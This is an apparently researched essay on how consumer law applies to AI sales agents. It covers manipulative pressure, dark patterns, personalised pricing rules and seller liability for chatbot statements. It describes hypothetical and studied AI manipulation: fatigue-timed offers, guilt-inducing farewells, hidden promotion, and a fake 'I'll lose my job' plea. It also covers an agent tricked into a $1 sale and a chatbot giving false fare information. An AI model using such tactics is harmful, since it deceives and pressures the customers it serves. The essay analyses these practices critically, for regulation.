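The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is hard to apply when an agent has learned a tactic from sales data and nobody chose it. The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, as well as those designed to do so, and the Act's preamble states that nobody needs to have intended the harm. Both points favour an authority, but a retailer could still argue that a technique nobody selected isn't purposeful. The preamble also protects common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, so an authority would have to consider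 ordinary consumer law too.

According to Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, chatbots face minimal obligations under the AI Act unless they use explicitly manipulative practices. The UCPD is therefore much more important for a shop's agent. It doesn't require significant harm, so aggressively pressuring a customer into a $60 purchase is enough to breach it.

### Pressure and dark patterns in American law

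The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness mentions "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", and gives the example of promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. A tired shopper is far less vulnerable than those patients. The conduct in *Arthur Murray Studio of Washington v. FTC* (1972) is closer to what might happen in a sales chat. The dance studios had used long, emotional sales sessions to push students into expensive courses, and an appeals court upheld an order that limited the contracts to $1,500. But Congress has since written the injury test into Section 5, so the FTC would now have to meet that test too.

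An individual customer might turn to state contract law, under which undue influence can make an agreement voidable. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher resigned after school officials came to his flat. He had been arrested and questioned by the police, and had not slept for about forty hours. A California appeals court allowed him to argue undue influence. It listed several signs of excessive persuasion, including discussion at an unusual time and an insistent demand to finish the business at once. An agent that waits until midnight and then demands an answer shows both signs, but few people would go to court over $60.

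Most American enforcement against manipulative selling online concerns dark patterns, which so far have usually been features of a screen. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. According to the FTC's complaint, players could buy items with a single press of a button while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Epic also locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies. More than a million users had complained about wrongful charges. The FTC treated both the charges and the locked accounts as unfair. (Epic paid another $275 million in a separate case about children's privacy.)

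Amazon agreed to a much larger settlement in September 2025, a few days into a trial about its Prime subscription. It paid a $1 billion penalty and set aside $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their informed consent and made cancelling deliberately difficult. To cancel, customers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", after Homer's poem about the long Trojan War. The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

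The Amazon case relied on both Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The Act applies to subscriptions and other offers that treat a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. Sellers must disclose the terms, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Act does not cover a single payment for a warranty.

Both settlements are weaker precedents for a persistent sales agent than their size suggests. The FTC mainly complained that customers hadn't knowingly agreed to pay or couldn't cancel. The tired washing-machine customer typed "fine, add it" knowing the price. The FTC would have to argue that a real agreement was still unfair because of how the agent obtained it, and no final judgment in Epic or Amazon tested that argument.

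### Whether rules for buttons cover dialogue

Some of the tricks in these cases are easy to use in conversation. A screen might make customers decline an offer by clicking "No, I don't care about saving money", while an agent can ask, "So you're happy to risk a huge repair bill?" An agent that asks one more question each time the customer tries to cancel is the equivalent of Amazon's cancellation pages.

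The FTC has already treated having to talk to an agent as an obstacle to cancelling a service. In November 2022 Vonage, an internet telephone company, agreed to pay $100 million in refunds. Customers could sign up online but had to phone a "retention agent" to cancel, a process the FTC called a dark pattern. Those agents were human, but a retailer would face nearly the same case if it let customers cancel only through an AI that kept arguing with them.

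An AI agent can also pressure people when they try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps (apps where users chat with an AI for company). In more than a third of them, the app answered the goodbye with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Their purpose was to hold users' attention rather than to make a sale, but leaving the chat is also a shopper's simplest way to refuse an offer.

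Whether a dark-pattern law covers such messages depends on its wording. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) notes that EU law has no official definition of dark patterns beyond online platforms. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a "user interface" that substantially impairs people's autonomy or choice, and it invalidates consent obtained that way. A retailer could argue that the interface is the chat window and that the agent's sentences are only content inside it. A court would probably reject this narrow reading, since customers use a sales agent by talking to it, but the retailer couldn't make the argument at all if the statute referred to conduct.

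Dickinson warns that technology-specific legislation tends to produce "bespoke but brittle rules", and the word "interface" is a fair example. The older parts of the UCPD avoid this problem because legislators wrote them for people talking to each other. Number 30 on its list of banned practices forbids telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if the consumer doesn't buy. An AI agent that writes "I'll lose my job if I miss my target" breaks that rule, and the fact that it has no job is no defence for the retailer. However, under general rules, an authority often needs a long investigation to establish that a practice was unfair.

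### What the proposed Digital Fairness Act would change

Article 10(1) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. That article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers, while the proposed ban would apply to every trader with an online interface.

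A ban on operating a manipulative online interface would probably cover a chat agent. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and that definition would easily include a chatbot. The word "operating" also helps, because a retailer operates the agent even if nobody designed the particular sentence it produced. If the agent timed an offer for when the customer was tired, an authority could argue directly that the timing manipulated the customer. It would no longer need to find a position of power or a significant loss of freedom, as it does under Article 8 of the UCPD.

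The proposal would also add a blacklist of dark patterns that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš counts ten of them among 62 banned practices. The ten include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also lists fake notifications, complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A fourth offer of the warranty fits that last description well, so an authority might not need evidence of how it affected anyone.

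CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) objects that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on extra login security or check a warning. CCIA represents technology companies, but the objection is reasonable, and legislators could address it by exempting security and privacy reminders. A sales agent should also be allowed to ask again in some cases. If a customer refuses the warranty on a $400 machine and then switches to the $950 one, the decision has changed, and mentioning the warranty once more seems harmless.

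The European Commission could add practices to the blacklist itself, without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, not just the digital ones. AI sales agents are a good argument for their view, because a human salesperson on the telephone can copy almost any conversational tactic that works for software, and a ban limited to online interfaces would not cover those calls.

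EDRi's *DFA position paper* (2026) had asked for a ban on "emotionally manipulative framing" that pressures people or distorts their decisions. EDRi is an association of digital rights groups, and Domínguez de Olazábal is one of its policy advisers. The item on presenting a refusal as the wrong choice covers some of this framing. It might cover "So you're happy to risk a huge repair bill?" but would not obviously cover repeated descriptions of dirty laundry. An authority would have to rely on Article 10(1) for those.

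The reworded vulnerability test has drawn objections from industry and campaigners. Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace the UCPD's "infirmity, age or credulity" with disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that personal circumstances, and not just membership of a category, can make a consumer vulnerable. The gravity wording comes from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices.

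Domínguez de Olazábal considers vulnerability situational and gives exhaustion, loneliness and financial pressure as examples. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports a similar view from Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament, who argues that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk. On this view, the gravity requirement is a weakness, because ordinary tiredness late at night may make someone easier to sell to without being grave. The new wording could even protect that person less than the Commission's current guidance, which treats vulnerability as situational.

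CCIA, by contrast, worries that the test will cover addiction and financial distress, and it considers the definition vague and subjective. It argues that traders would have to foresee vulnerabilities, so they might need to monitor customers and process sensitive data, which conflicts with data protection law. That could be a problem for a shop that collects very little information, but the argument is weak for a retailer whose agent already estimates how tired people are, because the retailer could comply by not using the estimate to sell.

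### How strongly AI persuades

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is closer to selling, because participants gave up money and did not just report a changed opinion. But donors get no product, so they have no specification to check and no rival offer to compare. Someone buying a washing machine, by contrast, can find the same model on another site for $30 less.

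An earlier set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain where the effect comes from. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to the individual mattered much less. The more persuasive models mainly supplied more information, and more of that information was wrong. If the same is true of shopping, a persuasive agent may be more likely to break the rules on deception than those on pressure. However, the small effect of adapting political arguments to individuals is weak evidence about what a sales agent could do if it knew that a customer's washing machine had broken.

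Hiding an attempt to persuade someone doesn't necessarily make it effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points. But a seller only needs a customer to agree once, at the checkout, and doesn't need to change their views on economic policy or influence them for eight weeks.

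The best evidence about hidden influence on shopping suggests that a chatbot can steer people's choices much more than search placement can. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page that gave sponsored books better positions or a chatbot instructed to promote them. They chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with search and 61.2% with the chatbot. Choosing at random would have produced about 20%, so the search placement had very little effect.

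Most participants did not notice that the chatbot was steering them. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence, which suggests that disclosure may not solve the problem. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion.

The result probably differs from the political experiment because people have views about economic policy and reasons to defend them, but few have a strong preference between two similar novels. It is therefore most relevant when the washing-machine agent steers a customer from a suitable $820 machine to a $950 one. It is less informative about the warranty, because the participants were going to get a book anyway and the chatbot only influenced which one. Tannenbaum's trial on real shopping sites, where an agent increased revenue per visitor by 10%, suggests that the effect on total spending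 is much smaller than the effect on choices between products.

None of these experiments measured whether people lost their freedom to refuse. The size of an effect doesn't show whether they did, since excellent advice might persuade many customers while pressure might work on only a few exhausted ones. If the offer timed to fatigue raises warranty sales from 7% to 11%, 89% of customers still refuse, and a study of average persuasion could easily overlook the four in a hundred who bought because of the timing.

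## Personalised offers and prices

A sales agent can tailor its prices to each customer as easily as it tailors its wording. No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires retailers to charge everyone the same price. Whether a personalised price is legal has mostly depended on why it differs and whether the customer knows, although several American states now ban some personalised prices outright.

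### Three reasons why customers pay different prices

A demand-based price changes with market conditions and is the same for everyone who looks at the same moment. For example, a retailer with a full warehouse might cut a $950 washing machine to $890 for all visitors. A personalised price is one that the retailer sets for one person using data about them, such as an offer of $860 to a returning customer whose purchase history suggests they would pay that much. A haggled price results from bargaining, as when the customer offers $800, the agent asks for $880, and they settle on $840.

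The usual names for personalised prices are unreliable. "Dynamic pricing" normally means demand-based pricing, but DLA Piper's *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) explains that Maryland's new law uses the term for a personalised price. Critics call personalised prices "surveillance pricing". The law firm Alston & Bird reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has criticised that term.

A discount that an agent gives one customer could be any of the three, depending on what information the agent used. A useful test is to imagine a second customer making the same bids to the same agent at the same moment. If both would get the same offer, the agent is haggling. If the agent would demand a higher price from the second customer because that customer has searched for emergency repairs, it is setting a personalised price, even though the conversation looks like haggling.

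Many agents will fail this test, because their software supplies customer data along with the conversation. A retailer that wants its agent only to haggle could give it just the stock level, the floor price and the customer's messages. The agent might still draw conclusions from a customer's spelling or the time of night. Market traders make similar judgements, but an agent can make them about half a million customers a year and keep records of what worked.

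### Who gains and who loses

Suppose three customers would pay at most $950, $860 and $740 for a machine that costs the retailer $700. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

| Price | Machines sold | Retailer's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $950 for everyone | 1 | $250 | $0 |
| $860 for everyone | 2 | $320 | $90 |
| $740 for everyone | 3 | $120 | $330 |
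| Each customer's maximum | 3 | $450 | $0 |

If the retailer has to choose one price, it will choose $860. If it can charge each customer their maximum, it earns another $130. Of that, $90 comes from the first customer, who would have kept it under the single price. The other $40 is newly created value, because the third customer now gets a machine they value at $40 more than it cost the retailer.

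The economic case for personalised prices depends on that $40 and on customers like the third one. Real software can't find anyone's exact maximum, so some of the benefit would probably go to the customer. If the retailer kept its price at $860 and offered only the third customer $730, it would earn $350, the buyers would gain $100 between them, and nobody would be worse off. Student discounts work roughly this way.

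However, a retailer that can tell the customers apart can also raise the list price to $950, then give the second customer $90 off and the third $210 off. Two of the three customers see a discount, and the retailer still takes the whole $450. A discount for one customer is therefore weak evidence that customers as a group are better off.

Competition limits what the retailer can charge. If a rival sells the same machine for $800 and everyone knows it, the retailer can charge at most $800, $800 and $740. It then earns $240, and the buyers keep $210. But this depends on customers comparing prices, which is harder if the rival's agent also makes each person a different offer. The FTC, in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), cautiously concludes from the limited research that personalised pricing probably raises profits, that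 some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods improve. One of the economics papers it cites, by Rhodes and Zhou (2024), found that consumers can do worse when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can.

The FTC also cites *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), in which Dubé and Misra used a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. They estimated that personalised prices would earn 19% more than the best single price. Customers would lose overall, but more than 60% of them would gain. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses hiring staff, so the figures are only a rough guide to how personalised prices would affect households buying appliances.

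Totals also don't show who pays more. Many people would accept rich customers paying $950 and poor ones $740, but customers may also pay more because they have few alternatives. The customer who would pay $950 may be someone with a broken machine, two small children and no car. Most of the FTC's examples of worrying practices are of this kind, such as a hotel that charges more because it believes a guest is travelling to a funeral, or a shop that charges a recent crime victim more for a security camera. Urgent buyers have always paid more because they have less time to look around, but a shop with one price on the shelf can't single them out.

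### The FTC's studies and the Instacart tests

It is not yet clear how often companies set prices this way. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools and advice to explain how their products worked. Its staff published early findings in January 2025, based on documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Those six had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers and clothing shops. Their tools could use data such as a person's location, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets.

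The staff relied largely on hypothetical examples to protect the companies' confidential information. In one, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. The price of each thermometer doesn't have to change, so the example is closer to steering than to personalised pricing. The study is good evidence that the tools exist, but it doesn't show how many customers paid more because of them. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from releasing the findings so early.

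On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026), chaired by Ferguson, announced an inquiry into personalised prices and pay. Smalley (2026) reports that it wants to know whether prices vary with personal data or loyalty programme membership. The nine companies that received orders are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026). They have 45 days to reply, so the FTC should have most of the answers by the middle of December. The orders are part of a market study, and the FTC has not accused any of the nine of breaking the law.

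Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' shops, was already controversial. In *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York's One Fair Price Act* (2026), Groundwork Collaborative, which campaigns on economic policy, credits its own investigation with revealing Instacart's pricing experiments. In September 2025, Groundwork, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers add the same items from the same shops to their baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. A box of eggs at one Washington supermarket had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

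Instacart said the tests assigned prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended them in December 2025, about two weeks after the investigation appeared. That month it also agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle an FTC lawsuit. The lawsuit concerned practices such as "free delivery" claims and subscription sign-ups, so it is not a precedent on price tests.

If Instacart's explanation is correct, two customers at the same shop paid different prices for eggs by chance, not because of demand, personalisation or haggling. A law against using personal data to set prices might not cover that, although customers might feel just as cheated. A retailer can also use random tests to prepare for personalised pricing, because they provide the data it needs to estimate how different customers respond to a higher price.

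### European rules on personalised prices

EU law allows most personalised prices but requires the seller to disclose that they are personalised. Since May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive has required a trader selling at a distance to tell the consumer, before the contract, if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. According to the legislation that added this duty, it doesn't cover demand-based prices. The trader also doesn't have to reveal which data it used or whether the customer is paying more than others. A notice such as "We personalised this price automatically" is probably enough to comply.

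In the best-known case, national consumer authorities and the European Commission acted against the dating app Tinder. Tinder had charged younger users less for its premium services without telling anyone. It had also offered personal discounts to people who showed no interest in paying the standard price. In 2024 it promised to tell users when it had personalised their discounts automatically, and why. The authorities therefore treated a personalised discount as a personalised price, so a retailer is unlikely to avoid the duty by only lowering its prices.

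It is less clear whether an AI agent that only haggles must make the same disclosure. The legislation's text doesn't mention profiling or personal data, and an agent that accepts $840 from one customer has automatically decided a price for that customer. But the preamble is about traders that assess people's purchasing power, and a customer who has just bid $800 already knows that the price is individual. A careful retailer would have the agent add, "I worked out this offer for you automatically." The main drawback is that more customers would realise they can bargain.

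Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a product or service. An extra $90 for a washing machine would almost certainly not qualify, but an unaffordable interest rate quoted by a lender's agent might. The lender would then need a specific justification, such as the customer's explicit consent, and would normally have to let the customer ask for a human to review the decision.

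The GDPR's ordinary rules matter more to the washing-machine retailer. It needs a legal basis for using purchase history to set prices, must tell customers that it does so, and may have to stop if they object. Health data have stronger protection, and customers may reveal them in a chat even if the retailer never planned to collect them. If a customer mentions that their child is having chemotherapy and needs clean bedding every day, the agent can't use this to refuse a discount unless the retailer has explicit consent or another narrow exception applies.

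The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban personalised pricing in limited cases. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling where it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A breach would automatically count as an unfair practice. Traders would not have to process extra data to identify vulnerable consumers. The blog considers the ban narrower than the headlines suggest.

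Article 13 would probably not help the customer with the broken washing machine, because a broken machine is unlikely to be grave enough to make them vulnerable under the proposal. A recently bereaved customer has a better chance, though the retailer might argue that a program's 80% estimate of bereavement is not reasonable certainty. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had asked for much more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It wanted to prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling, with some exceptions.

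The UK left the EU before the disclosure duty took effect and has no exact equivalent. A UK authority would have to argue that hiding the personalisation was a misleading omission. UK data protection law still applies, but legislation in 2025 relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions.

### New York's disclosure law and the state bans

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. If an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price, the seller must display this sentence beside the price, in capitals: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." In a chat, the disclosure naturally belongs in the message that contains the offer. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,000 per violation, so 500 offers without the disclosure could in theory cost a retailer $500,000.

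The National Retail Federation challenged the law, arguing that the compulsory sentence violated the First Amendment. In October 2025 a federal district court in New York dismissed the case, holding that the sentence was factual and uncontroversial. The ruling is encouraging for other states that want to require disclosure. It doesn't decide whether a state can ban personalised prices, though such a ban looks more like a rule about conduct than about speech.

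Three other states passed such bans in 2026.

| State | Sales the ban covers | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Tax-exempt food sold by large food retailers and delivery services | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Sales by retailers generally, and by delivery services | 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and certain household goods | 1 August 2027 |

Maryland's law prohibits using personal data to set a higher price, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). It applies only to food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, so it does not cover a washing-machine retailer. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that covered shops can still offer discounts, loyalty programmes and promotions.

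New Jersey's law is much narrower than the governor's announcement suggests. The State of New Jersey describes a ban on using personal information "to charge different prices for identical products", but Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026) explains that the legislature substantially narrowed the bill to groceries and related household necessities. These may well include washing powder, but probably not washing machines. The law is the riskiest of the three for the sellers it covers, because New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over personalised prices, including in class actions (Skadden, 2026).

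Connecticut's law matters most to the washing-machine retailer. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) sets pricing rules and also regulates data brokers, and the legislature passed a second bill on pricing. *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), from the shopping-centre trade association ICSC, calls the state's approach broad because it covers retail sellers and not only food shops. Other businesses that show prices online may have to disclose when they have used personal data to raise a price, according to Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026).

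All three states make exceptions for discounts. If an exception covers any reduction, the retailer in the three-customer example can list the machine at $950, take $90 and $210 off for the other two customers, and earn the same $450 as before. Consumer Reports wants Connecticut to allow discounts only if the seller publishes them and their terms, so that everyone who qualifies can get one. It also objects that consumers have to rely on the state's attorney general to enforce the law. New Jersey seems to have anticipated the problem with discounts, since Morgan Lewis describes its exception as covering those that a seller offers openly. An agent that mentions a discount only to customers whose data suggest they would otherwise leave is not offering it openly.

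New York may also soon go further. Its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the bill would prohibit businesses from using personal data such as browsing history, location or income to set individual prices. Olshan, another law firm, notes that the bill expressly allows coupons, loyalty programmes and standard promotions. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act, and does not appear to have signed or vetoed it. In November 2026, New York City's council approved a ban covering both goods and services, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

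Legislators wrote these laws mostly for shelf and website prices, so they fit haggling awkwardly. A customer's bid of $800 is information about that customer, but it isn't much like the browsing history or location data that worried legislators. A retailer whose agent sees only the bids has a good argument that it isn't violating the bans. That argument largely fails if the agent also sees the customer's search for emergency repairs.

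### The FTC's proposed policy on personalised prices

The FTC cannot ban personalised prices in general, because Congress has not given it the power. Its August 2026 proposal instead applies Section 5 to personalised prices that customers don't know about. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), and comments closed on 25 September. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

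The proposal is based on what customers expect. According to the FTC, people who open a product page reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at that moment. They don't expect this of insurance or loans, where the price depends on the individual's risk. If a retailer personalises a price where customers expect a uniform one, it should clearly disclose that the price is personal, the basis for it, and the types of data used. Omitting this information is likely to be deceptive, because a customer who knew could shop elsewhere or browse privately. It may also be unfair, since customers can hardly avoid a higher price they don't know about.

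This would require much more than EU law does. The agent might have to tell the customer with the broken machine, "This price is based on what we think you would pay, which we estimated from your searches on our site." Few retailers would want to send that message, and many would probably stop using the data instead, so a strict disclosure rule could have almost the same effect as banning its use.

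If the agent offers a price of $800 to most people who ask, the list price of $950 is the unusual one, and the retailer has used personal data to decide who pays it. The retailer might object that every visitor can see the list price and that it merely declined to offer this customer a discount. That objection would be persuasive if few people got a discount.

The proposal also relies on an assumption that could weaken with time, that customers expect everyone to pay the same price. The FTC cites research on whether people consider personalised prices fair, but no survey of whether they expect uniform ones. The assumption is plausible for an appliance website today. If personalised pricing spreads and the press covers it widely, fewer people will expect uniform prices, and it will be harder to argue that a seller deceives customers by not disclosing a personalised one. Customers would then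 have the least protection where personalised pricing was most common. State laws that ban personalised prices or require sellers to disclose them don't have this problem, because they apply whatever customers expect.

The FTC left open whether a fully disclosed personalised price can still be unfair. Private plaintiffs may get answers from the courts sooner. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* describes a growing number of class actions over the use of consumer data to set prices.

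### When data stand in for protected traits

A pricing program can disadvantage a protected group without any data on race or sex. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged different prices for the same online course depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be quoted a higher price. The company said it had set prices by region, and nothing suggests it intended to charge Asian customers more.

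In the EU, two directives prohibit racial and sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services, including indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in American law. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters out of reach on poles in a mostly Roma district. The company had treated everyone in the district alike, but the Court held that this could still be discrimination based on ethnic origin. A retailer that charged more in some postcodes could face the same argument. It would have to show that the difference served a legitimate aim and was necessary, and a higher profit margin is unlikely to be enough.

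American federal law gives customers less protection here. A Civil War-era statute, now section 1981 of Title 42, guarantees people of all races the same right to make contracts, but plaintiffs have to prove intentional discrimination. An unintended racial disparity caused by the use of postcodes would not be enough. Maryland's new law restricts how food retailers and delivery services use data about protected classes when they offer or sell goods. This restriction is easier to enforce than a test of intent, but it may not cover a program that uses only postcodes.

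The law on age-based prices varies by jurisdiction. No EU directive prohibits age discrimination in selling goods and services, so European authorities treated Tinder's age-based prices mainly as a failure to disclose them. A California appeals court let a customer sue Tinder for age discrimination for charging people over 30 more (*Candelore v. Tinder*, 2018). The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits age discrimination against adults unless the business can justify it.

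An AI agent that haggles without access to customer data might still offer some groups worse prices. In a 1995 study, Ayres and Siegelman sent trained testers to Chicago-area car dealers to bargain from the same script. The dealers offered white men lower prices than they offered women or Black men. An AI agent could pick up similar cues about race and sex from customers' names and how they write. The retailer could check for this at little cost by running the same bids through the agent under different names.

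### Discounts from a price nobody pays

Suppose the retailer lists a machine at $950 all year, but its agent gives almost everyone a discount. Of the last 1,000 buyers, 15 paid $950, and the typical buyer paid $810. The agent tells a customer, "This is normally $950, but I can do $850 for you." The customer believes they are saving $100, but they are paying $40 more than the typical buyer.

This is very probably deceptive in the US. The FTC's proposal on personalised prices quotes a 1965 Supreme Court opinion that treats it as deceptive "to state falsely that a product ordinarily sells for an inflated price", even if the buyer gets good value. In another case that year, *FTC v. Mary Carter Paint*, the Court upheld the FTC's finding against a company that advertised a free second can with every can of paint. The company had never sold single cans at the advertised price, so it had no basis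 for calling the second one free.

The retailer's best argument is that $950 was a real offer. Under the FTC's guides on deceptive pricing, a former price can be genuine even if nobody bought at it, provided the seller openly offered it in good faith for a reasonably substantial period. The $950 price was on the website every day, and anyone could have paid it. But the retailer knew that its agent would undercut the price in nearly every conversation, which makes good faith hard to show. The agent also said "normally", which most customers would take to mean the price people usually pay.

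"Our list price is $950, and I can offer you $850" is safer, because both statements are true. It may still mislead, because according to the guides, many shoppers assume a list price is what a product generally sells for. The retailer could solve the problem by lowering the list price to a price that a reasonable number of customers pay, or by having the agent offer $850 without comparing it with anything.

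The EU has a more precise rule for announced discounts. Under Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, the trader must state the lowest price it charged in at least the previous 30 days, and the Court of Justice held in *Aldi Süd* (2024) that it must calculate the reduction from that price. If the website sold the machine to everyone for $830 three weeks ago, the retailer can't advertise $850 as a $100 reduction from $950, because $850 is higher than the earlier price.

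The Commission's guidance excludes genuinely individual reductions from this rule, so a single offer in a chat would usually fall outside it. The rule probably does cover a banner that promises $100 off to everyone who opens the chat, because the retailer has announced that discount to the public. The UCPD applies in both cases, and its Article 6 covers false claims about a "specific price advantage", which describes the agent's $100 saving well. The UK has no 30-day rule, so an authority there would have to rely on the UK's general law on misleading information, which is similar to the UCPD.

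Telling customers that an offer is "for you" can also be deceptive. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against encyclopedia sellers who told customers that they had been specially selected for free books and a reduced price. An agent that offers 985 out of 1,000 buyers a discount "just for you" is doing much the same. Even if the agent did choose the price for a particular customer, the FTC's proposal would treat "specially selected" as probably misleading, because the customer would take the price as a favour and not learn that the retailer had estimated how much they would pay.

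## When the seller answers for what its agent says

Suppose the retailer's agent makes three sales that the retailer regrets. It sells one washing machine for $700, $20 under its floor price. It sells another for $1 to a customer who tricked it. It sells a third for $720, as authorised, but includes a free five-year repair warranty that the retailer has never offered. All three customers have an order confirmation and a copy of the chat, and they want the retailer to honour those terms.

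In such cases, a court has to decide separately whether the agent's statement counts as the retailer's (lawyers call this attribution), whether the exchange produced a contract, and whether the retailer can escape the contract because of a mistake. The $1 offer may count as the retailer's statement without obliging the retailer to deliver a machine for $1. A retailer can also owe compensation for a misleading answer even when there was no contract about it.

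### Whether the agent's words count as the seller's

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, its reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after the trip.

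According to Business Law Today, Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt claimed C$880. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports the airline's defence that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for these fares. The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

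Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member in the Air Canada case, wrote that the airline was "in effect" arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Most accounts attribute that wording to the airline itself. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" in a passage quoted by the law firm Lerners. He treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another, so the link did not relieve the airline of responsibility.

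Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024). Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave false information, and caused a loss because Moffatt relied on it. Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. The decision does not bind other courts. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might also have had a defence that Air Canada lacked.

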